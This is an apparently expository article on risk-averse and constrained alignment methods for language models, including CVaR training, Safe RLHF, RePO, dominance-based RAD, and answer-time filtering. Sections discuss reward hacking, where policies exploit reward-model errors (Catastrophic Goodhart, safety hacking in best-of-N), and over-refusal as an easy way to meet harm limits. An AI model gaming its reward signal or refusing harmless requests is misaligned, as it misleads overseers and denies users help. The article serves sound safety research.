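InfAlign trains for the worst of several responses by turning rewards into ranks, which discards how bad the worst one is. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) keeps the scores and averages the lowest of them. Several groups have trained language models to raise CVaR, and they report better results on the worst 10% to 40% of responses or prompts, with little or no drop in average performance. None tested failures as rare as one in ten thousand.

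### An average over the tail

For a fraction α, value at risk (VaR) is the score that marks off the worst α of outcomes, and CVaR is the average score within that worst fraction:

VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α

CVaR_α(Z) = the average of Z over its worst fraction α

Suppose policy A scores 1.0 on 990 of 1,000 responses and −9.0 on the other ten, while policy B always scores 0.85.

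| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| VaR at 5% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| CVaR at 5% | −1.00 | 0.85 |
| CVaR at 1% | −9.00 | 0.85 |

The worst 5% of A's responses, ten failures and forty good answers, average −1.0. The failures don't affect VaR because they make up only 1% of the responses, so it would still be 1.0 even if each failure scored −9,000. A has a higher CVaR than B only when α is above two thirds.

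A common shorthand for CVaR, the average of all scores at or below VaR, goes wrong when many scores are tied. Every one of A's responses scores 1.0 or less, so the shorthand gives 0.90. A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 avoids the problem. Liu and colleagues, the group behind *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* and not the one behind *LiPO*, write it as

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[max(0, η − Z)] }

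For policy A at 5%, an η of 1 gives 1 − 20 × 0.1 = −1.0. An η of 0 gives −1.8 and an η of 2 gives −20, so 1 is the best choice, and it is also the VaR. The formula replaces sorting with an ordinary average and one threshold that gradient descent can learn.

The formula also limits how much extra weight a failure can get. Each point of shortfall below the threshold is multiplied by 1/α, so when α is 10%, the worst responses get at most ten times their usual weight. If clipping has shrunk an overdose's score from −1,000 to −10, tenfold weight makes it count as only −100.

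### The eight answers under CVaR

The exact solution of the RLHF objective carries over if CVaR replaces the average reward and the KL penalty stays as it was. For a given η, the objective is ordinary RLHF with max(0, η − r)/α as a penalty in place of the reward, so

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(−max(0, η − r(y)) / (αβ))

Above the threshold, responses keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. Below it, the odds depend on the reward gap divided by αβ instead of β. Training for the worst 25% (α = 0.25) therefore acts on bad responses as if β were a quarter of its real value.

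The next table applies this to the eight answers to the parent. The rewards are the original quality labels, the reference policy is equally likely to write each answer, and β is 0.2. This objective has more than one local optimum (a policy that no small change improves). Training from the reference policy settles at one with a threshold of 0.60.

| Answer | Trained on the average | Trained on the worst 25% |
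|---|---|---|
| Correct dose, clearly laid out | 45% | 25% |
| Correct dose, less clear | 27% | 25% |
| Correct dose in a long essay | 13% | 25% |
| Directions to the dosing chart | 7.8% | 25% |
| General advice | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Refusal | 1.7% | 0.06% |
| Useless reply | 0.83% | 0.003% |
| Overdose | 0.50% | 0.0004% |

The overdose becomes more than a thousand times rarer, from 5,000 in a million answers to 4. Both policies have a KL divergence of about 0.64 from the reference policy, so the difference doesn't come from letting one change more. But ordinary quality gets worse. The average label drops from 0.82 to 0.77, and the parent is as likely to get the long essay as the clear answer.

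This is the best case for training on the tail, because it requires only a reward model that ranks the overdose near the bottom, without severity labels. But it assumes that training reaches that optimum. The published methods also differ slightly, in that they subtract each response's share of the KL penalty from its reward before finding the tail.

### Narrowing the batch

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, made the idea practical with a small change to RLHF. They first fine-tune the model on positive or non-toxic text, so that it can already produce some good responses. Each training step then has four parts:

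1. Draw a batch of prompts, 128 in most experiments, and write one completion for each.
2. Score the completions with a reward model.
3. Sort them and keep only those with the lowest returns.
4. Update the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, using the completions that remain.

A policy that trains only on failures from the start may never learn what success looks like, so the method keeps the whole batch for the first 30 steps. It then lowers the fraction it keeps at a steady rate, reaching the target 95% of the way through training. On a task with 194 steps and a target of 40%, the batch shrinks from 128 completions to about 95 at the midpoint and reaches 52 only for the last ten steps or so. Most of the training is therefore less risk-averse than it would be at the target fraction.

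The tasks were to continue a film review positively and to continue Wikipedia comments or web text without toxicity. The table compares the trained models on all prompts and on the hardest prompts, which are those whose own text scored worst. Higher scores are better, but scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model and task | RLHF, hardest prompts | Risk-averse, hardest prompts | RLHF, all prompts | Risk-averse, all prompts |
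|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 | – | – |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia comments | 1.69 | 2.06 | – | – |
| GPT-2, web text | 2.56 | 2.83 | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | −1.51 | −1.11 | 1.01 | 1.24 |

The gains on the two toxicity tasks are several times larger than the variation between training runs. The GPT-2 gain on film reviews is less certain, because scores varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 between runs. The single run of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, reached a time limit on the computer after only 70% of the training data.

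The average improved too, which is odd because RLHF trains for the average directly. Chaudhary and colleagues found that the risk-averse models had slightly higher perplexity, meaning they were a little worse at predicting ordinary text, and attribute this to more aggressive changes. The risk-averse models may simply have moved further from the reference policy. If so, RLHF with a weaker KL penalty might raise the average as much. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would show whether the gain comes from training on the worst responses.

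The method samples one completion per prompt, so the lowest scores in a batch come largely from the most hostile prompts. This mixes the risk from bad prompts with the risk of a rare bad response to any given prompt, and the results above measure only the first. A model could do well on hostile prompts and still recommend an overdose once in ten thousand answers to a polite parent.

The scores don't measure severity either. One test prompt ended by calling a film awful and its plot stupid. The risk-averse model added that the acting "was fantastic and I loved", which raised the reward model's sentiment score from −2.99 to +0.69 even though it was a poor continuation of the review.

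### An adjustable level of risk

Liu and colleagues measure risk over responses. In their objective, each prompt has its own tail, and training raises the average of those tails:

maximise E over prompts of CVaR_α(reward − KL penalty), over the policy's responses to that prompt

A policy trained this way can't offset a dangerous answer to one question with a good answer to another. At each step, the method draws 32 responses to each of eight prompts, and a small network predicts the threshold η for each prompt. Responses at or above the threshold all get the same credit, and those below it lose credit in proportion to their shortfall. With α at 25% and the eight answers equally likely, the threshold is 0.15. The best answer and the useless reply both get a credit of 0.15, while the overdose gets −0.25. As the overdose becomes rarer, the threshold rises and training starts to penalize the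 useless reply.

The method's main novelty when it appeared in September 2026 was making α an input to the model. Training draws α from five values between 0.1 and 0.9, and a small gating network uses it to mix five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. For Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, this adds about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time. A developer could then set one α for medical questions and another for fiction, without training a model for each.

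The table gives results for Pythia-70M on two tasks. The safety scores come from a cost model that covers 19 kinds of harm, and the film scores are the probability that a continuation is positive. The researchers drew 64 responses per prompt and averaged the scores of the worst 20% or 80%.

| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Films, worst 20% | Films, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
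| Worst 10%, method of Chaudhary and colleagues | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 50%, same method | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Worst 90%, same method | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the safety task, the model trained on its worst 10% of responses did much better on the worst responses than the model trained on its worst 90%, and slightly better on nearly the whole distribution. The film task shows the expected conflict, since the model trained on its worst responses was ahead on the worst 20% but behind on the worst 80%. However, the film scores varied by about 0.25 between runs, so the conflict could be noise. The main comparisons also don't include a model trained on the plain average, and the closest substitute is the model trained on its worst 90%.

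Liu and colleagues repeated the safety test with Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the scores match those of Pythia-70M too closely to count as independent confirmation. For the five models trained at fixed risk levels, all 20 safety scores for Pythia-2.8B are exactly 0.05 higher than the matching scores for Pythia-70M. For Llama-3.1-8B, 18 of the 20 are exactly 0.11 higher and the other two are 0.12 higher. Separate training runs on models that differ a hundredfold in size wouldn't normally produce this pattern, so all three sets of scores need to be reproduced before anyone relies on them.

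Nobody has a good rule for choosing α. Liu and colleagues note that energy planners often try values from 0.1 down to 0.01, but their experiments go no lower than 0.1. If a model recommends an overdose once in 10,000 answers, the worst 10% contains 999 other answers for every overdose, so most of the training effort would go into improving dull or mildly unpleasant replies. Dominance constraints limit the whole distribution of harm, so they don't require choosing a single α.

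### Risk over opponents

The May 2026 paper *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* applies risk aversion to preference games, a different form of preference training. In these games, a response's value is its chance of beating a response from an opponent, usually a copy of the same policy, averaged over everything the opponent might write. The paper's method replaces that average with a risk measure, so a response's value depends mainly on the opposing responses it is least likely to beat.

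Aversion to risk over opponents can unexpectedly stop the objective from distinguishing between the worst responses. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to write each of the eight answers to the parent, the judge always prefers the higher-ranked one, and a tie counts as half a win. On average, the useless reply wins 0.19 of its games and the overdose 0.06. With CVaR over the worst quarter of opponents, which here means the two strongest answers, the best answer scores 0.75, the second-best 0.25, and the other six 0. The useless reply and the overdose now score the same, and the objective is top-weighted. If the judge gave probabilities instead of certain verdicts, the effect would be weaker, but a response's results against good answers would still count most.

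The experiments used the PKU-SafeRLHF data and measured the tail over prompts. A response won only if a language model ranked it higher and a cost model scored it as safer. The table shows the average percentage win rate against eight other models or model settings on the worst 12.5% of prompts. The entropic risk measure, an alternative to CVaR, smoothly increases the weight on outcomes as they get worse.

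| Training | Random prompts | Safety and preference conflict | Most severe harms | Mild harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
| Entropic risk, strong | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 36.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| CVaR, worst 12.5% | 30.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 |

The policy trained with strong entropic risk came first in every column. The two CVaR policies did better than ordinary training on random and conflicting prompts but slightly worse on both groups of prompts chosen for harm. The CVaR policy trained on the narrower tail usually did worse than the one trained on the wider tail, even when tested on the worst 12.5%. Each result comes from 100 samples, so that tail contains only about a dozen, and the reported uncertainty on random prompts is around nine to twelve points. The evidence suggests that some kinds of risk aversion help,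 but not that training on a narrower tail is better.

The researchers say the method provides robustness without a "performance tax". On random prompts, the best risk-averse policies kept their preference win rate and gained one to three points on safety. Their responses also varied much less than those of earlier policies, which the researchers count as a benefit because it makes the policies predictable. But win rates give little information about how harmful the remaining losses were.

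The same framework can apply a risk measure to prompts, pairs of responses, or groups such as annotators, and it extends to DPO. Applying CVaR to DPO's losses would train on the pairs with the highest losses, which RAPPO discards. These pairs are comparisons the policy gets wrong rather than harmful responses, and some may be mislabelled. With a squared loss, a risk-averse average over pairs or prompts changes how training reaches the ideal policy for a given prompt but not the policy itself, because that policy already fits every pair perfectly.

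### When the bad responses stop appearing

CVaR is defined over all the responses a policy might write, but training uses only a sample. With 20 draws from policy A, the worst 5% is a single response. 82% of such samples contain no failure, so A's estimated CVaR is 1.0 and A looks better than B. Averaged over many samples, the estimate is −0.82 instead of the true −1.0. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* shows that this kind of bias shrinks as the sample grows and corrects for it using the same sample, though no correction can reveal the content of failures missing from the sample.

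Bad responses become harder to train against as training succeeds, since the policy writes them less often. A response that it never writes during training can become rarer only indirectly, when other responses gain probability or the policy generalises from similar failures. If an overdose comes up once in 10,000 answers, the worst 10% of nearly every group of 32 samples will not include one. Lowering α makes this harder, since a method that uses only the worst 1% of its samples discards the other 99%.

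The two-model method that Zhao and colleagues tested on offensive completions of "This man is a" addresses this problem. They call it RePULSe and published it in October 2025. The second model learns to write what the policy should avoid, and aims for this distribution:

σ(y) ∝ π(y) · e^(−b · r(y))

A response is likely under σ if it has a low reward and the policy has some chance of writing it. Suppose the policy writes an overdose once in 10,000 answers, the reward model scores the overdose at −6 and everything else at 2, and b is 1. The second model's target rate for writing the overdose would then be 23%.

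Each training step combines two updates. The policy learns from the rewards on its own responses as usual, and training also lowers its probability of producing bad responses written by the second model. Since the second model matches σ only roughly, the method weights each of its responses by σ(y) divided by the second model's probability of writing it. Both models train at the same time, so the second keeps searching for the policy's remaining failures. Its training favours covering many kinds of failure over finding a single reliable one.

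In the main experiments, the researchers trained two small models on 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some designed to provoke bad answers. SmolLM-135M gave responses of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B up to 100. The researchers plotted average reward, including the KL penalty, against the share of responses that scored below a very low cut-off.

For Llama-3.2-1B, RePULSe gave a better trade-off than the alternatives. For SmolLM it did so only where bad outputs were already fairly rare, which is where the theory predicts an advantage. Measuring the tail with CVaR led to similar conclusions. A version that searched for bad responses among the policy's own samples, much as Chaudhary and colleagues do, did worse, which is good evidence that the second model causes the improvement. RePULSe also seemed to resist an automated attack better, though the test covered only ten prompts.

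Generating a second set of responses roughly doubles the computation. Zhao and colleagues accounted for this by giving every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the policy. It still performed better when training was close to finished. With a weaker KL penalty, which left the policy more to learn, standard methods with twice as many updates did better.

It isn't clear whether the approach would work on a current model. The second model starts from the policy, and if the policy almost never fails, the second model has few failures to learn from. The approach also relies on the reward model. If the reward model misses the misplaced decimal point, σ gives the overdose no extra probability, and the second model isn't trained to write it. If the approach works, it produces a model trained to be harmful, which someone could steal or leak.

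RePULSe looks for bad responses to given prompts, whereas adversarial training looks for prompts that cause bad responses. In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research applied adversarial training to what it called high-stakes reliability. It tried to make a filter so dependable that a story-writing model would almost never describe someone getting hurt. People and software searched for passages that got past the filter, and the researchers added those passages to its training data. The two approaches can work together, since a model that writes rare bad responses can also write them for newly found prompts.

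### Learning from the reward model's mistakes

All these methods pick the worst responses by score, so they also tend to select responses whose scores are too low by mistake. If a reward model's errors are as large as the real differences in quality, and both follow independent normal distributions, then on average half of a low-scoring response's shortfall from the mean is error. A sceptic could therefore say that tail training mostly teaches a policy to avoid responses its reward model scores low, whether or not they are bad.

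The best-known mathematical work on extreme reward errors concerns scores that are too high. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as true value plus error, and examines whether the KL penalty stops training from raising the measured reward without raising true value. The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

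Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.00016. Its true value is practically the same as the reference policy's. Targeting even larger and rarer errors achieves the same gain with a smaller KL divergence, so no KL penalty rules this out. If the chance is e^(−t) instead, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty lets true value rise without limit if true value has no upper bound.

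The researchers then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. The researchers also used an optimiser to search for text with extreme scores. If the policy produced the highest-scoring text from that search 1% of the time, average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. So the danger seems to have been absent from those two models. But the tests measured rewards, not errors, and the researchers accept that real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

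Training on the worst fraction of responses partly protects against scores that are too high. In the Rockafellar-Uryasev form, a response gets no further credit once its score clears the threshold. The threshold therefore sets an upper bound on the reward, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe. However, if the reward model gives the overdose a score of 0.97, ordinary training with β at 0.2 leads to an overdose in 33% of answers, and training on the worst 25% of responses still leads to one in 24%.

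Scores that are too low have the opposite effect. Suppose the best answer in the same example mentions the danger of an overdose, and the reward model wrongly scores it at 0 as dangerous advice. Ordinary training leaves that answer with 0.7% of the probability, and tail training leaves it with less than a hundredth of that. The difference matters little in practice, because ordinary training already almost eliminates the answer. A reward model that marks down every answer containing a dose would be a more serious problem. Tail training would then push harder towards refusals, and the measured tail would improve as refusals increased.

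A separate judge can detect some of these problems. Chaudhary and colleagues scored their models with the same classifiers that had supplied the training rewards, so their tests can't rule out that the models learned the classifiers' quirks. Liu and colleagues also used Gemma 4, a Google model that had no part in training, as a judge. On the safety task, it almost never preferred the untrained model to the one with an adjustable α. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be entirely an artefact of the cost model, but the check counted wins and didn't compare training on the tail with training on the average. Liu and colleagues suggest asking people to score a set of responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores, which would test the tail without relying on a reward model.

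## Is a limit on harm better than a single risk-averse score?

A developer who trains on one score has to decide in advance how much harm to accept for a given gain in helpfulness. The developer can instead keep helpfulness as the objective and set a separate limit on harm. This is attractive for rare disasters, because people may agree that an assistant should almost never give advice that poisons someone, even if they disagree about how many good answers would outweigh one poisoning. But the best-known method limits average harm, and a policy can meet that limit while still occasionally recommending an overdose.

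### Two models and a limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard version. Annotators marked each answer as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other more often on these separate judgements (69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.65%).

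Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. Ordinary Bradley-Terry scores have no meaningful zero, so the cost model's loss has an extra term that compares each response with an imaginary one on the border between safe and harmful, which has a cost of 0. Harmful responses should then get positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

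The researchers wanted to maximise reward subject to a limit on every response the policy might write:

maximise E[r(x, y)], with c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every y

They thought reinforcement learning would struggle to guarantee this, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[r(x, y)], with E[c(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where d adjusts how strict the limit is. Training enforces it with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as an exchange rate between help and harm. The policy trains on r − λ · c, with the usual KL penalty. When the average cost is over the limit, λ rises, and when the average is under the limit, λ falls.

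After three rounds of this training, human labelers judged 2.45% of the model's responses to the researchers' test prompts harmful, down from 53.08% for the original Alpaca-7B, an early open model. People also found the final model more helpful. Dai and colleagues then tried seven fixed exchange rates between 0.01 and 100, and none did as well as the adjustable one.

That comparison looks like evidence for limits over single scores, but the mathematics is less favourable. For any λ, the best policy is

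π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β)

and the limit only determines which λ to use. Some fixed rate would therefore give the same policy. The seven rates may have missed it, since the only ones between 0.5 and 5 were 1 and 2, or a changing λ may make training go more smoothly. A limit on average cost is a way to find an exchange rate when the developer knows the acceptable level of harm but not the price.

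### What an average limit permits

Safe responses have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. Suppose a safe answer to the parent has a cost of −10 and recommending an overdose has a cost of 1,000. A hundred safe answers then offset one overdose, so a policy that recommends an overdose once in every 101 answers has an average cost of zero and meets a limit of zero.

| Cost of a safe answer | Cost of an overdose | Overdoses within the limit |
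|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| −10 | 1,000 | 1 in 101 |
| −10 | 20 | 1 in 3 |

The middle row makes the safe answers look safer, which permits ten times as many overdoses. The bottom row uses costs closer to those of real cost models, which seldom give a disaster a score near 1,000.

Training can also use up the whole allowance. Suppose the reward model fails to detect the misplaced decimal point and gives the overdose 0.90 for helpfulness, while the cost model detects it and assigns the overdose a cost of 1,000. The other seven answers keep their quality labels and have a cost of −10 each. With β at 0.2 and a reference policy equally likely to write each answer, overdoses would make up 26% of answers without a limit. With the limit, λ rises to about 0.0007 and overdoses fall to 1 in 101, but the limit creates no pressure to reduce them further. Fixing λ at 0.01 instead would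 have almost eliminated them.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". They found it in practice too. After they trained Llama-3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, its average cost was −6.92, well within a limit of zero, yet 23% of its responses were unsafe by the same cost model. Their remedy, RePO, replaces the cost with max(0, c), so a safe response earns no credit however safe it is:

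maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · E[max(0, c(x, y))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here λ never decreases, but the researchers cap it to keep training under control. In the next table, the change in reward measures helpfulness relative to the model before safety training.

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
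| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

The cost model in the table also supplied the training signal, so GPT-4's ratings are more independent. GPT-4 ranked the methods in the same order but rated more than a quarter of even the best model's responses unsafe. The two models mostly scored responses to different prompts, which may explain part of the difference between their columns.

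The better version of the limit, RePO's, is close to a risk-averse score. Its penalty is much like the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula for CVaR, which also counts only the amount by which a response is on the wrong side of a threshold. RePO keeps that threshold at the border between safe and harmful, while CVaR's moves with the tail.

Peng and colleagues prove that their objective is equivalent to a limit on every response, but only if λ can grow without bound. Nguyen and colleagues rely on a similar result, that their fixed penalty on unsafe responses becomes a limit on every response as it goes to infinity. With any finite penalty, the overdose still has some probability.

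### A guarantee about the average

Even a sound limit on the average is hard to verify from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test to Safe RLHF and call the result HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest, with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost. The trained model then answers the reserved prompts, and it passes if

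average cost + t · s / √m ≤ limit

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of responses, and t depends on the confidence required. For 90% confidence t is about 1.28, so with 4,000 responses and a standard deviation of 10, the average has to be at least 0.2 below the limit. If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

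In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit on harm. The researchers also tightened the limit for Llama-3.2-3B in steps from 0 to −12, running each setting only once. HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed those at −9 and −12. HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the test.

The guarantee about average harm can hold without preventing a rare disaster. If one answer in 10,000 recommends an overdose and has a harm score of 1,000, while the others each score −10, the true average is about −9.9 and the model correctly passes.

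The guarantee can also be false. Suppose the overdose costs 200,000, which makes the true average about +10. A test of 4,000 responses contains no overdose 67% of the time. Every cost is then −10 and the model passes, although the method is supposed to be wrong at most 10% of the time. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is far from true here. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that needs only an upper and a lower bound on the costs. But with costs between −10 and 200,000, a model whose sample average was −10 would need about 460 million test responses to pass.

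### Comparing whole distributions

In March 2026 some of the same researchers proposed replacing the average altogether. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the full distribution of costs under the trained policy with the distribution under the reference policy, using first-order stochastic dominance. By this standard, one policy is safer than another if, for every cost t, its responses exceed t no more often than the other's do. This amounts to a separate limit at every level of harm, so fewer insults can't make up for more poisonings.

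In an invented example, a safe response has a harm score of −10, a mild harm 5, a severe harm 50 and a catastrophe 1,000. The "even" policy halves mild and severe harms and does not change how often catastrophes occur. The "uneven" policy cuts mild and severe harms by 90% but makes catastrophes five times as common.

| Policy | Cost above 0 | Cost above 10 | Cost above 100 | Average cost | Average of worst 10% |
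|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 11.01% | 1.01% | 0.01% | −7.8 | 10.5 |
| Even | 5.51% | 0.51% | 0.01% | −8.8 | 1.5 |
| Uneven | 1.15% | 0.15% | 0.05% | −9.3 | −2.9 |

The uneven policy has the best average, both overall and across the worst 10% of responses. Only the even policy passes the dominance test, because in every column its share of responses is no higher than the reference policy's.

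Dominance also settles many arguments about how risk-averse to be. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of responses don't exceed. A spectral risk measure is

ρ = ∫ w(q) · Q(q) dq, for q from 0 to 1

where the weights w average 1 and never fall as q rises. Equal weights give the ordinary average. CVaR over the worst 10% puts a weight of 10 on the most harmful tenth and 0 on everything else. An exponential version that the researchers tested rises smoothly from 0.16 for the safest response to 3.2 for the most harmful. If one policy dominates another, its Q is at least as low at every q, so it does at least as well on all these measures at once.

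The training method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), doesn't enforce dominance itself. It requires a minimum total improvement over the reference policy:

∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q)) dq ≥ κ

The max discards every part of the distribution in which the trained policy is worse. The uneven policy therefore scores higher than the even one, both with equal weights (1.87 versus 1.05) and with CVaR weights (17.1 versus 9.0). Its scores would be the same if the penalty for a catastrophe were a million.

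Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't guarantee dominance. The promised improvement in spectral risk holds in full only if the trained policy is nowhere worse than the reference policy. They report that the part where it is worse typically shrinks towards zero during training. That is reassuring about common harms, but a comparison based on samples would rarely include a one-in-10,000 response.

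Dominance is also an easy standard to meet when the reference policy is poor, and the one in these experiments gave safe responses only 55% of the time. The method also pools harm across prompts, so a policy could recommend more overdoses to parents and still dominate if it gave fewer equally harmful answers to other people. The risk-conditioned method of Liu and colleagues prevents this trade-off by treating each prompt's tail separately.

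### What RAD achieved

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B using reward and cost models based on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate preferences for helpfulness and harm. They ran each version with three random seeds, sampled two responses per prompt, and gave Safe RLHF a matching limit. The table shows the reduction in average cost relative to the model before preference training, on an arbitrary scale. GPT-4o-mini, which had no part in training, judged whether RAD's or Safe RLHF's response was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts. The remaining comparisons were ties.

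| Training | Safe responses | Reduction in average cost | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 0.93 | 138.5 | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 147.1 | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 126.8 | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 147.9 | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, power (3q²) | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 135.9 | 30.4% | 20.7% |

As expected, the CVaR version did clearly better than Safe RLHF on the worst tenth of costs but reduced the average cost by about 8% less. It produced the largest number of safe responses, but was less helpful than Safe RLHF as measured by the reward model. The exponential and power versions were nearly as safe as the CVaR version and about as helpful as Safe RLHF. In the preference games described earlier, a smooth increase in weight also did better than CVaR's sharp cut-off.

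The same cost model trained the policies and measured the share of safe responses, so that result may partly reflect that model's quirks. On HarmBench, the more independent test, the CVaR version's lead of 3.7 points is smaller than the variation between seeds (7.8 points for wins and 6.6 for losses). The power version's lead of about 10 points is more convincing.

Safe RLHF also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from RAD, so the fairest way to test the weights is to compare versions of RAD. Moving from equal weights to CVaR raised the share of safe responses from 0.92 to 0.97, although the equal-weight runs varied by 0.05. The evaluation distinguishes mild harm from lethal harm only through the cost model's scores.

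### Limits when the model answers

A service can also check each response before anyone sees it and withhold every response that fails. Users then have zero probability of seeing those responses, which no finite penalty in training can achieve. Harmful responses that the check misses can still reach users.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each response a budget for harm, set at 10 in their experiments. A cost model charges the response as the text grows, and charges are never negative:

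remaining budget = 10 − (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_t)

A dangerous sentence uses up some of a response's harm budget, and later reassuring sentences can't restore it. Unused budget from one response can't be applied to another. If the budget runs out, the method treats the response as infinitely bad. The full version of the method gives less weight to harm that comes later in the response.

The researchers prove that a policy with a finite expected cost under this rule is safe "almost surely", meaning with probability one. The core of the argument is that any positive chance of an infinite cost would make the expected cost infinite. But the theorem assumes that such a policy exists and that someone has found it. Their software, InferenceGuard, approximates it by sampling several continuations at a time and keeping the most promising. A small network predicts which ones will stay within budget.

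InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within budget for Alpaca-7B and all of them for Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained with Safe RLHF. So "almost surely" describes the ideal policy, and in practice the search exceeded the budget on about 9% of responses for Alpaca-7B, the less safe model. The researchers leave deliberate attacks for future work.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets the trade-off between reward and harm when the model answers, without changing the model's weights. A hospital and a novelist could use the same model with different trade-offs. However, the method limits expected harm, so safe responses can still offset harmful ones.

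The simplest way to limit harm at answer time is to draw N responses, remove those that a safety model rejects, and show the one that a reward model scores highest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) examines what happens when the safety model makes mistakes. A few unsafe responses get through, and if the reward model scores them highly, drawing more responses makes it more likely that one of them is shown. In an artificial test, 1% of candidates were unsafe responses that passed the safety model and had highly variable reward scores. The share of selected responses that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192.

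The effect was much smaller with real models. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B 714 harmful requests, sampled 256 responses to each, and filtered them with Llama Guard 3. They then used a separate classifier from HarmBench to check which selected responses were actually unsafe.

| Reward model | Unsafe with 1 draw | Unsafe with 256 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |

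Both rows use the same responses and the same filter, so the reward model alone accounts for the difference. Beaver is the helpfulness model from Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues trained it to judge helpfulness regardless of harm, and in one of their examples the more helpful reply to a question about becoming a serial killer is the one that complies. That may be why Beaver gives high scores to unsafe responses that get past the filter. If so, separating help from harm has a drawback, because when the harm score fails, the helpfulness score can make the failure worse. A reward model that also penalises harmful answers offers some protection when the filter misses them.

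Wachi and colleagues also tested a selection rule that limits how strongly the reward model can favour any response. With Beaver, it kept the unsafe rate closer to the starting level, but with Skywork the unsafe rate was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for plain selection. No selection rule can remove the errors the filter has already let through, and here the starting rate of 9.1% was a larger problem than the increase.

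### Refusing harmless questions

Refusing is the easiest way for a model to stay within a limit on harm, which can lead to what researchers call over-refusal. For example, a cautious model may turn down a parent who asks for a child's painkiller dose because the question mentions a drug, a child and a quantity.

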